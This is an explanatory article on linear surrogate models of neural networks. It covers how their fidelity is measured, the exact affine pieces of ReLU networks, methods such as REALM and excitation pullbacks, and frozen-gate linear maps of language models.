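# Linear surrogate models that track the internal states of trained neural networks

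## What a linear surrogate is and how its accuracy is measured

A neural network computes its output in layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is linear, since the layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant. The network also applies a few nonlinear operations between these linear steps. They let it compute functions that a linear map can't, but they make it hard to work out from the weights how the output depends on the input. A linear surrogate is a linear map, usually with a constant added (strictly an affine map), that stands in for a nonlinear part of a trained network or for the whole network. Researchers build linear surrogates so that they can analyze the network with linear algebra. For example, they can multiply the maps of successive layers together, find the few input directions that matter most, or predict the effect of changing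 one internal value. Some researchers also use surrogates to make models smaller and reduce the computation needed to run them.

One can compare a surrogate with its network on their final outputs, their hidden states (the vectors a network holds at a given layer or time step), or their responses to a deliberate change. Good agreement on one does not imply the same on the others.

People also call networks linear in a looser sense, meaning that they store concepts as directions in their hidden states, which one can add, scale and remove. The blog post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* collected evidence for this, though its author agreed in the discussion below the post that the map from input to output is clearly nonlinear. A linear surrogate approximates all or part of that map, so it holds only at one input, only on average, or only for one part of the network.

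### The nonlinear parts of a network

An activation function acts on each entry of a vector separately. The three that matter here are

- ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
- GELU(x) = x·Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution
- SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function

SiLU is also called Swish, although Swish is strictly the family x·σ(βx), and SiLU is the case β = 1 (Ye, *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, 2026). ReLU, GELU and SiLU all have the form x·F(x) (*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations*, 2026). For ReLU, F is a step from 0 to 1 at zero. F(x) is a gate, which is a factor computed from the input that multiplies a signal and so determines how much of it passes.

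Nearly all current language models are transformers. The original transformer used ReLU, and GELU became standard with early language models such as BERT and GPT-2, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026). Most newer models use gated linear units, which multiply two different linear functions of the same input. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed several of them for the feedforward layers of transformers, including SwiGLU(x) = SiLU(Wx) ⊙ Vx, where W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. *Prox* (2026) reports that SwiGLU is now the most widely adopted variant, used by models including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. A related design, the bilinear layer, drops the activation function and computes Wx ⊙ Vx, which is still nonlinear because doubling x quadruples the output.

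Normalisation rescales a whole vector. RMSNorm, a common form, computes h / (‖h‖/√d) for a vector h of d numbers, then usually multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Doubling h leaves the result unchanged, which is impossible for any linear map except the one that always returns zero.

Softmax attention moves information between tokens, the word pieces that make up a text. For the token at position i it computes Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ, a weighted sum of linear functions of the tokens. The weights are A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k), where the queries Q and keys K are also linear functions of the tokens, d_k is the length of a key, and softmax exponentiates each row and rescales it to sum to one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this formula is linear in the tokens once the pattern A is fixed.

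The residual stream is the running sum in a transformer to which each attention and feedforward layer adds its output. A block consists of one attention layer and one feedforward layer, with their normalisation and residual additions. After L blocks, the state is h⁽ᴸ⁾ = h⁽⁰⁾ + Σ (a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾), where a⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of the attention layer in block l and m⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of the feedforward layer. The sum is linear in these outputs, but the layers compute them nonlinearly.

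If we remove the activation functions, gates and normalisation and hold the attention patterns constant, two successive layers compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. This equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is a single layer with one matrix and one constant vector. Residual connections don't change this, because x + Wx = (I + W)x. By the same step, a hundred layers reduce to one, and the whole network can do no more than linear regression. Anything more that a deep network can do comes from its nonlinear parts, and methods for building surrogates differ in how they handle those parts.

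### One curve and three lines

SiLU is simple enough to show the main choices with a single input number. At x = 1, the gate is σ(1) = 0.731, so the output xσ(x) is also 0.731.

The derivative of SiLU is σ(x) + x·σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). At x = 1 it equals 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928, and the tangent line is 0.928x − 0.197. For a function of many variables, the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, takes the place of the slope.

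A frozen gate is a gate held at the value it took on one input, so that its output is linear in whatever the gate multiplies. Freezing σ at 0.731 gives the line 0.731x. Like the tangent, this line is a pointwise surrogate, which is computed for one input and has to match the original function only at that input.

The least-squares surrogate is the linear surrogate with the smallest average squared error over a chosen distribution of inputs. For SiLU with inputs x from the standard normal distribution, it is 0.5x + 0.207. SiLU is the sum of x/2 and a function symmetric about zero. The surrogate keeps x/2 and replaces the symmetric function with its mean, 0.207.

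| x | SiLU | Tangent at 1 | Frozen gate at 1 | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.269 | −1.124 | −0.731 | −0.293 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.586 | 2.193 | 1.707 |

The least-squares line is the only one of the three that is wrong at x = 1. It is by far the most accurate at x = −1 and the least accurate at x = 3. Which line is better depends on what we want to use it for.

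The tangent best predicts how the output responds to a small change in the input. Moving x from 1 to 1.1 raises SiLU by 0.094; the tangent predicts 0.093, the frozen gate 0.073 and the least-squares line 0.050. The frozen gate predicts too small a rise because a larger input also opens the gate further, and freezing removes that part of the response. But its line has no constant term, so it expresses the whole output, 0.731, as a multiple of the input. This makes it better for dividing an output among its inputs than the tangent, which has a constant term of −0.197 that belongs to no input. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) draws the same contrast for SiLU. Ordinary backpropagation uses the exact derivative, while the paper's method multiplies the signal by σ(z) without differentiating that factor. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze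 the gates, normalisation and attention of entire language models in this way and recovered their outputs almost exactly, though only at the input where he froze them.

The least-squares line has the lowest mean squared error of any line over a function's usual inputs, because it is chosen to minimize that error. Over standard normal inputs, it reproduces about 80% of the variance of SiLU. The frozen gate reproduces about 49%, and the tangent is less accurate than a constant. But the least-squares line depends on the input distribution as much as on the function. For inputs clustered tightly around 3, its slope is about 1.09, more than twice the slope for standard normal inputs, and it nearly coincides with the tangent at 3. A claim that a layer is "80% linear" should therefore specify the inputs.

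### Measures of fidelity and what they miss

The usual score for hidden states is R², the share of the variance of a target that a surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the true state, ĥ is the surrogate's estimate of it, h̄ is the mean state, and the sums run over all tested tokens. The fraction of variance unexplained is one minus R². The surrogate is fitted on calibration data, which are inputs run through the network to collect its states, and its accuracy should be measured on other data.

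R² pools squared errors, so it depends mostly on the directions with the most variance and the tokens with the largest norms. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the effect of a dominant direction. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rebuild a hidden state from a few active features; they are not linear surrogates, but researchers score them in the same way. On the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction that is easy to reproduce. They left 33.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share in the overall score. Individual tokens can distort the score too. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error at layers 6 to 15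 of Qwen3-8B, and it excludes every token whose squared norm was more than 20 times the layer's median. The paper also notes that it calculates "explained variance" without subtracting the mean h̄. The result is a share of squared length, not of variance, so if the mean is large, a surrogate that captures little else can still score high.

A surrogate can also score well by predicting almost no change. *When does dissipation help neural surrogates learn open quantum dynamics?* (2026) describes neural networks trained to follow a small quantum system through time. The networks learned to predict an almost static state. Their squared error was low because the entries of the state change little in absolute terms, but their fidelity to the true trajectory (a physical measure of overlap, where 1 is a perfect match) stayed between 0.18 and 0.29 in all 45 runs. Similarly, when a transformer block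 adds little to a large residual stream, a surrogate that copies the block's input gets a high R², so it is more informative to score how well the surrogate predicts what the block adds.

For networks that run over many steps, a surrogate's measured error depends on which state it starts from. One-step error is its error after a single layer or time step when it is given the network's true previous state. Free-running error is its error when it is fed its own earlier outputs over many layers or time steps. A surrogate with a small one-step error can still become inaccurate over many steps, because its slightly wrong output becomes the next input, which may be unlike anything in the calibration data. The error may then grow or shrink. Free-running error measures this effect but does not show which layer caused it.

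To test outputs, one builds a replacement model, a copy of a network in which some layers have been exchanged for surrogates and which is then run as a whole. Three scores are common for language models:

- The KL divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), compares the original's probabilities p for the next token with the replacement's probabilities q, averaged over positions. It is zero only if they are identical.
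- Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first.
- Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, the negative log-probability that a model assigns to the token that actually follows in a text.

Top-1 agreement is the coarsest measure, because two models can favour the same token everywhere and still assign quite different probabilities. Perplexity has a subtler defect, since it compares the replacement with the text and not with the original model. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), reconstructed hidden states improved next-token prediction over the original model, but their KL divergence from that model was more than four times that of a standard autoencoder (495 against 109). The paper treats this as sharper prediction, not as damage. That may be fair if the goal is a better predictor, but a surrogate is meant to track a particular network, so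 even better predictions count as a deviation if they differ from that network's.

Many papers convert cross-entropy into a recovery score, where 1 means no loss of performance and 0 means performance equal to a crude baseline. For the baseline, *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the states with their mean, whereas *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) replaces them with zeros. Zeros usually harm performance more, which gives the same reconstruction a higher score, so readers should check the baseline before comparing scores across papers.

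KL divergence is the strictest of the output scores. *FACE* (2025) uses it because a small error in the states does not by itself guarantee similar predictions. A small KL divergence does, since by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between the two output distributions is at most √(KL/2). For a small error Δ in a hidden state, the KL divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. R² weights all directions equally, but the later layers amplify some and ignore others, as *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) explains. A surrogate with a mediocre R² may therefore barely change the output, while one with an excellent R² may change it severely. A low KL divergence is also no evidence that the surrogate is accurate in the directions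 that the later layers ignore.

The remaining measure is agreement under interventions, which compares how the network and the surrogate respond to the same change in an input or hidden state. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how much this adds in *Surrogate Fidelity*. Their surrogates were whole language models standing in for other language models, not linear maps, but the same comparison can be made for linear surrogates. On yes-or-no questions, the squared correlation between two models' log-odds for the answer had a median of 0.718 over pairs of eleven models. When the researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and correlated the resulting changes, the median fell to 0.451. Models that agreed on the answer often differed in which sentence mattered. Part of the higher figure came from the difference between questions whose correct answer was yes and those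 whose correct answer was no. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the squared correlation was 0.66 overall, but 0.42 and 0.35 when the two groups were measured separately. Intervention tests cover only the interventions that researchers try, and deleting a sentence can produce prompts that neither model would normally receive.

### Matching outputs without matching states

A surrogate can give the right output on every input and still have different hidden states from the network it models. Take a two-layer linear network, y = W₂W₁x, and any invertible matrix Q. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, since Q⁻¹Q cancels, but the hidden state W₁x becomes QW₁x. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed in *Not all solutions are created equal* that even when such a network has to fit a set of data, its hidden states can be almost arbitrary. In one demonstration, they chose weights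 that solve the task perfectly and arrange the hidden states of the training items in the shape of an elephant. Requiring small weights, or robustness to noise in the weights, removes most of this freedom, but requiring robustness to noise in the input does not.

In practice the evidence is weaker still, because researchers test outputs on finitely many inputs. Work on surrogates commonly distinguishes agreement on a sample from equality on the whole domain, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) treats the two as separate problems. A small experiment in the blog post *how far can observation take us* suggests that testing more inputs may not solve the problem. The post describes a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute exclusive-or, and enumerates its subcircuits, which are the networks left after removing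 some neurons and connections. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. Adding noise to the inputs and scaling them far outside the training range still did not distinguish the two best candidates.

Matching the hidden states at every layer greatly narrows the range of computations a surrogate could be performing. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms. Many of them produce the same sorted list, but two that also agree on the contents of memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. He still found an exception within a single layer. When he trained a sparse replacement on the absolute-value function, with one input repeated many times in the training data, it devoted a feature to that input, although the original function has no such feature. Penalising differences between the Jacobians of the replacement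 and the original largely removed the feature, which is a reason to compare how the two respond to small input changes as well as their states. Replacements that span several layers can go wrong in more ways. In a toy model with a known mechanism, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports replacements that matched the model's behaviour but turned a computation of several steps into a sum of one-step computations.

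### Eshbaugh's linearity score

The simplest linear surrogate ignores the hidden states and maps input directly to output. Dao and Lee (2020), in *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation*, listed such linear approximations among the methods that need no access to a network's interior, and noted that they perform worse than the network. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, measured how closely a linear surrogate matches its network. The linearity score λ(f) is the R² between the output of a trained regression network f and that of its least-squares surrogate. A score of 1 means that the network computes a linear function over the tested inputs, however complicated its weights are.

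He trained small ReLU networks on four datasets, fitted a linear surrogate to each network's predictions, and compared the networks and surrogates with an ordinary linear regression on the data. The first three numeric columns give R² against the true values.

| Dataset | Linear regression | Network | Surrogate of the network | λ(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
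| Concrete strength | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| California housing | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Synthetic, x·sin(x) | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

For medical costs, the surrogate reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's output, but it predicts costs no better than a linear regression fitted without the network. The network's entire advantage over linear regression is in the remaining 8%. Concrete and housing show the same pattern with lower scores. The synthetic function is symmetric about zero, so the best line through it is flat and the surrogate captures none of the variance in the network's output.

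Eshbaugh concludes that fidelity to a network does not guarantee accuracy on its task. This is correct, but the result was almost inevitable. A well-trained network's errors have almost no linear trend in the inputs, so the best line through its predictions is essentially the best line through the data. Fitting a line to the network therefore amounts to linear regression on the data, and the surrogate loses whatever the network had gained over linear regression, since that gain is by definition nonlinear.

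## The exact linear pieces of ReLU networks

A single linear map can generally only approximate a ReLU network, but a collection of affine maps can reproduce it exactly. The input space divides into a large number of regions, and the network is exactly affine on each one. We can calculate the map for any region directly from the network's weights.

### Deriving the map

The gate of a ReLU neuron is 1 if the neuron's input is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole layer, we can put the gates into a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. A network with two hidden layers then computes

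- h₁ = D₁(W₁x + b₁)
- h₂ = D₂(W₂h₁ + b₂)
- y = W₃h₂ + b₃

Substituting each line into the next gives

y = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃)

The first term is a matrix times the input. The bracket is a constant in which each bias has passed through the weights and gates that follow it. Stopping one step earlier gives the map for the second hidden state, h₂ = D₂W₂D₁W₁x + D₂W₂D₁b₁ + D₂b₂, so these surrogates match the network's hidden states as well as its output. Deeper networks have maps of the same form, with more factors in the products.

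D₁ and D₂ are the only parts of the formula that depend on x. Their zeros and ones together make up the activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Within a region the formula is exact for every input, whereas a pointwise surrogate generally has to match the network at only one input. Each gate in the first layer depends on the sign of a linear function of x, so it divides the input space with a flat boundary. Once D₁ is fixed, the inputs to the second layer's gates are also affine in x, so those gates add more flat boundaries. Every region is therefore a polyhedron. As *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) points out, several activation regions can lie within one linear region, on which the network is a single affine map. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has different patterns for positive and negative x but equals x for both.

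For ReLU, unlike SiLU, the tangent and the frozen gate give the same line, because the gate doesn't change within a region and so contributes nothing to the derivative. The matrix in the formula is the Jacobian J, which any deep learning library can compute, and the constant is y − Jx.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

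Its two gates give four activation patterns.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | −x₁ + 3x₂ |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ |
| inactive | active | −2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| inactive | inactive | 0 |

At (2, 1) the neurons receive 3 and 1, so both are active. The map −x₁ + 3x₂ gives −2 + 3 = 1, and the network gives 3 − 2·1 = 1. The map also exactly predicts the effects of interventions that stay inside the region. For example, raising x₁ to 2.5 lowers the output of both the map and the network to 0.5.

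At (1, 2) the second neuron's input is −1, so the neuron is inactive and the network outputs 3. The linear map computed at (2, 1) gives −1 + 6 = 5, which is 2 too high because the map still includes the second neuron's term, −2(x₁ − x₂), which the ReLU sets to zero at (1, 2). The boundary between the two regions is the line x₁ = x₂, only 0.71 from (2, 1). The map's coefficients, −1 and 3, do not show how close this boundary is.

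### The number of regions

N neurons have 2ᴺ conceivable activation patterns, but usually no input produces most of them. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) gives a standard lower bound on how many linear regions a network can have. With n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons, some choice of weights produces at least on the order of (n/n₀)^((L−1)n₀)·n^n₀ regions. This bound grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. With two inputs, a single layer of 100 neurons can divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. For the same neurons in five layers of 20, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁰, up to a constant factor.

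Ordinary networks have far fewer regions than these extremes. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) cites Hanin and Rolnick's result that, in a randomly initialised network, the expected number of regions along a straight line is only proportional to the number of neurons. In the paper's experiments, the data occupied even fewer patterns after training.

But inspecting these maps directly is still impractical. A large image network has millions of gates, and two inputs share such a map only if all of their gates agree. If there were just 10,000 gates, each with an independent 99.9% chance of agreeing, only about one pair of inputs in 22,000 would share a pattern. Real gates aren't independent, but Cheng, Na and Li (2026) also note in *REALM* that a trained network may have a different pattern for almost every input. A complete list of maps could then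 be about as long as the dataset.

It may be possible to describe a trained network with fewer linear pieces. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier work which found that many regions of trained networks are locally redundant, meaning that their affine maps are similar. If one could find such regions, one could merge them with little loss of accuracy.

### Reading a hidden neuron in input space

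Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, applied the formula to individual hidden neurons. Before applying its activation function, a neuron computes v, a weighted sum of the previous layer's state plus a bias. Substituting the map for that state gives v = ŵ·x + b̂. Since ŵ has one entry per input, we can display it as an image for an image network, however deep the neuron is. The projection is "switched" because ŵ and b̂ change whenever a gate does.

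The affine map is exact, but its output v can be divided among the inputs in more than one way. One difficulty is that the constant b̂ doesn't belong to any input. Szymanski and his colleagues find the point c closest to x at which the map equals zero, and credit input j with (xⱼ − cⱼ)ŵⱼ. These contributions add up to v. Each one equals v·ŵⱼ²/‖ŵ‖², so they all have the same sign as v. In the worked example at (2, 1), they are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂, although raising x₁ lowers the output. The plain products ŵⱼxⱼ are −2 and 3, which also add up to 1 but show the opposing effects.

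The researchers looked for patterns shared by a layer's neurons by putting the neurons' contributions into a matrix and computing its singular value decomposition, which breaks the matrix into orthogonal patterns ordered by strength. They also did this separately for inactive neurons, which are left out of explanations traced back from the output. About 48% of the neurons in the image classifier VGG16 were inactive on a typical ImageNet photograph. An inactive neuron still has a ŵ and a negative v, and |v|/‖ŵ‖ is the shortest distance the input would have to move to switch the neuron on if no other gate changed first.

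Szymanski and colleagues then compared the resulting images for a trained network and a randomly initialised one, using 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. The contributions and the strongest patterns were highly correlated between the two networks, so they showed little about what training had changed, even though they came from an exact map. For the next two patterns, the correlation was almost as low as for ordinary gradients.

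### How gates and weights divide the work

Merging regions ignores some differences between gates, so it matters how much a network relies on them. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, separated the gates from the weights by writing the output as a sum over paths. A path runs from one input through one neuron in each layer to the output. Its value is the product of the weights along it, and its feature is that input multiplied by the gates along it. For a network without biases, the output is the sum of feature times value over all paths. The worked example has four paths, with values 1 and 1 through the first neuron and −2 and 2 through the second. All four are open at (2, 1), but only the first two are open at (1, 2).

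Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 80.32% accuracy. They froze a copy of it to supply the gates for each image, then trained a second network with those gates from random initial weights. The second network reached 79.68%, compared with 67.09% when the gates came from an untrained network. The experiment shows that other weights can replace the original ones if the gates are kept. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that the gates store almost all the information the network has learned, because the second network's weights also learned from the labels, and weights trained with an untrained network's gates already reached 67%. A single affine map keeps the weights but discards the variation in the gates, which suggests that it discards much of what training achieved.

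Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, looked for cases in which the gates vary in only a few ways. They used gated deep linear networks, in which gates supplied from outside switch parts of an otherwise linear network on and off. One can turn any ReLU network into such a network by copying its gates, but the copy is easier to understand only if the neurons fall into a few groups, or pathways, whose gates switch together.

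Jarvis and colleagues found such a solution on one small task. A ReLU network with one hidden layer received an item and one of three contexts, and had to output the item's properties, some of which depended on the context. A gated network with four pathways was enough to imitate it. One pathway was always active, and each of the other three was active in two of the three contexts. This gated network matched the ReLU network's loss throughout training and reproduced the relative positions of its hidden states almost exactly. A more obvious design, in which each context pathway was active in only one context, did not match the ReLU network. When they added a second hidden layer, the runs of both networks varied, but typical runs of the two agreed closely.

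### REALM: merging patterns into regimes

Cheng and colleagues apply the idea of a few shared gating patterns to ordinary datasets. Their method, REALM, replaces a trained network (the teacher) with a small set of linear models, one for each group of activation patterns, or regime. It has three stages:

1. Train a student network with one wide hidden layer, of 256 or 512 neurons, to imitate the teacher's outputs as well as the true labels. The student has far fewer regions than a deep network.
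2. Record the student's activation pattern s(x) for each input, and group the patterns around K centres μ₁, …, μ_K. The distance Dₖ(x) is the average of (sⱼ − μₖⱼ)² over the hidden neurons, with extra weight on active ones. Regime k receives weight πₖ(x) ∝ exp(−βDₖ(x)), where β rises during fitting until most inputs belong almost entirely to one regime.
3. Fit a linear model eₖ in each regime, with a penalty on large coefficients. The prediction is Σ πₖ(x)eₖ(x), with a softmax inside each eₖ for classification.

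A separate logistic regression, the explanatory gate, learns to predict the regime from the input, so a user can see why an input belongs to a particular regime. For small regimes in tabular data, REALM adds synthetic inputs and labels them with the teacher.

The tests used three image datasets and three tabular ones: Bike Sharing (hourly rentals), California Housing (house prices) and Covertype (types of forest). The table gives the root-mean-square error for Bike Sharing and California Housing, where lower is better. For Covertype it gives the AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks members of a class above non-members, where 1 is perfect.

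| Dataset | Regimes K | One linear model | REALM | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| California Housing | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.525 | 0.515 |
| Covertype | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

REALM closes between 45% and 70% of the accuracy gap between a single linear model and the teacher. The student is nearly as accurate as the teacher, so almost all of the remaining gap comes from replacing the student with a few linear models. Cheng and colleagues take REALM's strong performance as support for their claim that the student is approximately affine within each regime. That claim is hard to accept on Bike Sharing, where REALM's error is more than 50% higher than the student's.

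These scores measure accuracy on the task. The paper gives no direct measure of fidelity, such as R² against the teacher's outputs, but its errors imply a lower limit on the disagreement. On Bike Sharing, the root-mean-square difference between REALM's predictions and the teacher's must be at least 142.3 − 89.5 = 52.8 rentals, or REALM's own error would be smaller. REALM's last stage fits the linear models mainly to the true labels, so it doesn't aim for close agreement with the teacher. The regimes come from the student's neurons, so REALM gives no information about the teacher's hidden states.

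The image datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a set of 3,670 flower photographs. REALM nearly matched the teacher on MNIST with ten regimes. Its linear models for images act on features from the student's learned convolutional layer, so they aren't linear in the pixels. Some regimes were easy to recognise. On MNIST they separated writing styles, such as upright and slanted, and on CIFAR-10 they sorted dogs largely by pose and framing.

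Increasing the number of regimes, K, from 5 to 200 steadily improved results on Covertype and California Housing, but Bike Sharing did best with 10 regimes and results on CIFAR-10 got steadily worse. With more regimes, each linear model has fewer examples to learn from. A large K also makes the result harder to interpret. With 150 regimes on California Housing, the explanatory gate predicted the regime with an AUC of only 0.738, compared with 0.988 or more on the other two tabular datasets. The linear model for the largest California Housing regime used all eight input features.

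### Excitation pullbacks: softening the gates

One can explain a class score by multiplying the output direction for that class by the transpose of the affine map's matrix. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* calls the result a pullback, and in a ReLU network it is the ordinary gradient. The gradient can change abruptly when the input crosses a boundary, because a neuron's gate switches from 0 to 1 as the neuron's input z rises past zero. The paper's method replaces this gate with a smooth function of z/τ, where τ sets the width of the transition. It does this only in the backward calculation, so the network's predictions stay the same.

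Softening the gates can be justified as averaging over nearby inputs. If z is normally distributed around its current value with standard deviation σ, the average gate is Φ(z/σ). If the gates also vary independently, the softened map approximates the average of the exact maps in the surrounding regions. However, the softened map no longer reproduces the network's output. In the worked example at (1, 2), the exact map is x₁ + x₂. With a sigmoid gate and τ = 0.6, the softened map is about 0.68x₁ + 1.31x₂, which gives 3.30, while the network gives 3. The softened map includes 16% of the second neuron's effect, even though that neuron is inactive there.

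The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and three pretrained networks, two convolutional (ResNet50 and VGG11) and one transformer (PVT). The researchers replaced gradients with pullbacks in four explanation methods and scored the results on five measures. Pullbacks scored better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and gradients in 7, while the other 7 were inconclusive. The evidence for softening comes from the two convolutional networks, where pullbacks scored better in 33 of 40 comparisons. PVT's gates were already smooth, and the method froze them without softening them further.

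For single-step explanations of ResNet50, infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in output when the input changes, fell from 83.3 to 6.0. Sensitivity to small input changes fell from 0.95 to 0.12. A likely reason for both is that even modest changes to an image cross many region boundaries, beyond which the exact map no longer applies but an average over regions still roughly does.

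The researchers also changed images by taking a few steps along the softened pullback for a chosen class. This produced recognisable features of that class, such as an ostrich's neck and beak, whereas steps along the gradient mostly produced noise. But on ResNet50, the pullback explanations for different classes resembled each other more than the gradient explanations did (0.21 against 0.002, where zero is best). The researchers suggest that this is because the classes share visual features.

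The first version of the paper, from 2025, called the method excitation pullback. It also hypothesized that during training a ReLU network comes to approximate a simpler model, which is linear in path features that a fixed transformation computes from the input, like those of Lakshminarayanan and Singh. Under this hypothesis, gradients look noisy because the hard gates obscure the simpler model, and softening the gates reveals it. The revised main text omits the argument for this hypothesis.

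On ImageNet, softened maps made better explanations on most of the measures tested, but this doesn't show that the simpler model exists. Convincing pictures are weak evidence, since some visualisation methods produce similar ones for untrained networks. Being linear in some set of features is also a weak property, because the output scores of almost any network are linear in its last hidden state. Testing the hypothesis would require building the proposed model with its fixed features and measuring how closely it reproduces the network's outputs on new images.

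## Freezing gates, normalisation and attention at one input

In most current language models, the gates, normalisation factors and attention weights vary continuously with the input, so these models have no exactly affine regions like those of a ReLU network. But fixing all of these factors at their values for a single prompt leaves a linear map that gives the same output as the model for that prompt.

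In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) freezes the gates, normalisation factors and attention weights of complete language models at one input. The paper introduces the detached Jacobian, the matrix that results from differentiating a network with these values held constant. It is the final version of *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*.

### Building the detached Jacobian

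Every nonlinear element of these models has the form A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. Freezing replaces A(x) with A(x∗), its value at the chosen prompt x∗. In the table, ∗ marks values recorded while the model processes that prompt.

| Element | Original | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | h / (‖h‖/√d) | h / (‖h∗‖/√d) |
| SiLU | x·σ(x) | x·σ(x∗) |
| GELU | x·Φ(x) | x·Φ(x∗) |
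| SwiGLU | SiLU(Wx) ⊙ Vx | SiLU(Wx∗) ⊙ Vx |
| Attention | Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ | Σⱼ A∗ᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ |

For SwiGLU, Golden freezes the whole factor SiLU(Wx), not only the sigmoid inside it, so the input acts only through V. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Each token i enters as an embedding x∗ᵢ, a vector of learned numbers, and the model produces an output embedding y∗, from which it computes its scores for the next token.
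2. Mark the frozen factors as constants for the purpose of differentiation. In the software library PyTorch this takes a call to `detach()` for each factor, and it leaves the model's output unchanged.
3. Differentiate the output embedding with respect to each token's embedding. This gives one matrix per token, J⁺ᵢ.
4. Multiply each matrix by its token's embedding and add the results: y∗ = Σᵢ J⁺ᵢ x∗ᵢ.

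Differentiation is only a convenient way to collect the matrices. Once the factors are constant, the model is a linear function of the embeddings, and the derivative of a linear function is its matrix. One could also multiply the matrices of the layers by hand. For a prompt of one token, the attention weight is always 1, and a block of a model like Llama 3 turns the state h into (I + F)(I + B)h, where

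- B = W_O W_V G₁/r₁ is the attention layer
- F = W_D S V G₂/r₂ is the feedforward layer

Here r₁ and r₂ are the frozen denominators of the two normalisations, G₁ and G₂ are diagonal matrices of their learned scales, S is a diagonal matrix of the frozen SwiGLU factors, and W_O and W_D are the layers' output matrices. This product resembles the product of weights and gates in a ReLU network, except that the entries of S can be any numbers. In longer prompts, the frozen attention weights also carry vectors from one token's position to another, and J⁺ᵢ is the sum over all routes from token i to the output. Each J⁺ᵢ multiplies only token i's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole prompt, so the same first word has a different matrix in each prompt.

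The sum in step 4 equals the output only if the layers have no biases. A bias is a constant, so differentiation removes it, and the sum omits what the biases contribute. Many open-weight models, including those Golden tested, have linear layers without biases. In a model with biases, one could add back the missing constant, as in a ReLU network, but that part of the output could not be attributed to any token.

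In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) had already frozen attention weights and normalisation denominators to explain the predictions of transformer classifiers. They wanted the input tokens' scores to add up to the model's output, a property called conservation. Golden's matrices also have this property, but for every entry of the output embedding instead of a single output score.

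### Reproducing an output and predicting a change

Suppose a model computes y = M(x)x. A small change dx in the input then changes the output by

dy = M(x)dx + (dM)x

The detached Jacobian is M(x). Like the frozen gate for SiLU, it reproduces the output when multiplied by x but omits the second term, which accounts for how the factors change with x. The ordinary Jacobian includes both terms, but multiplying it by x generally doesn't give the output.

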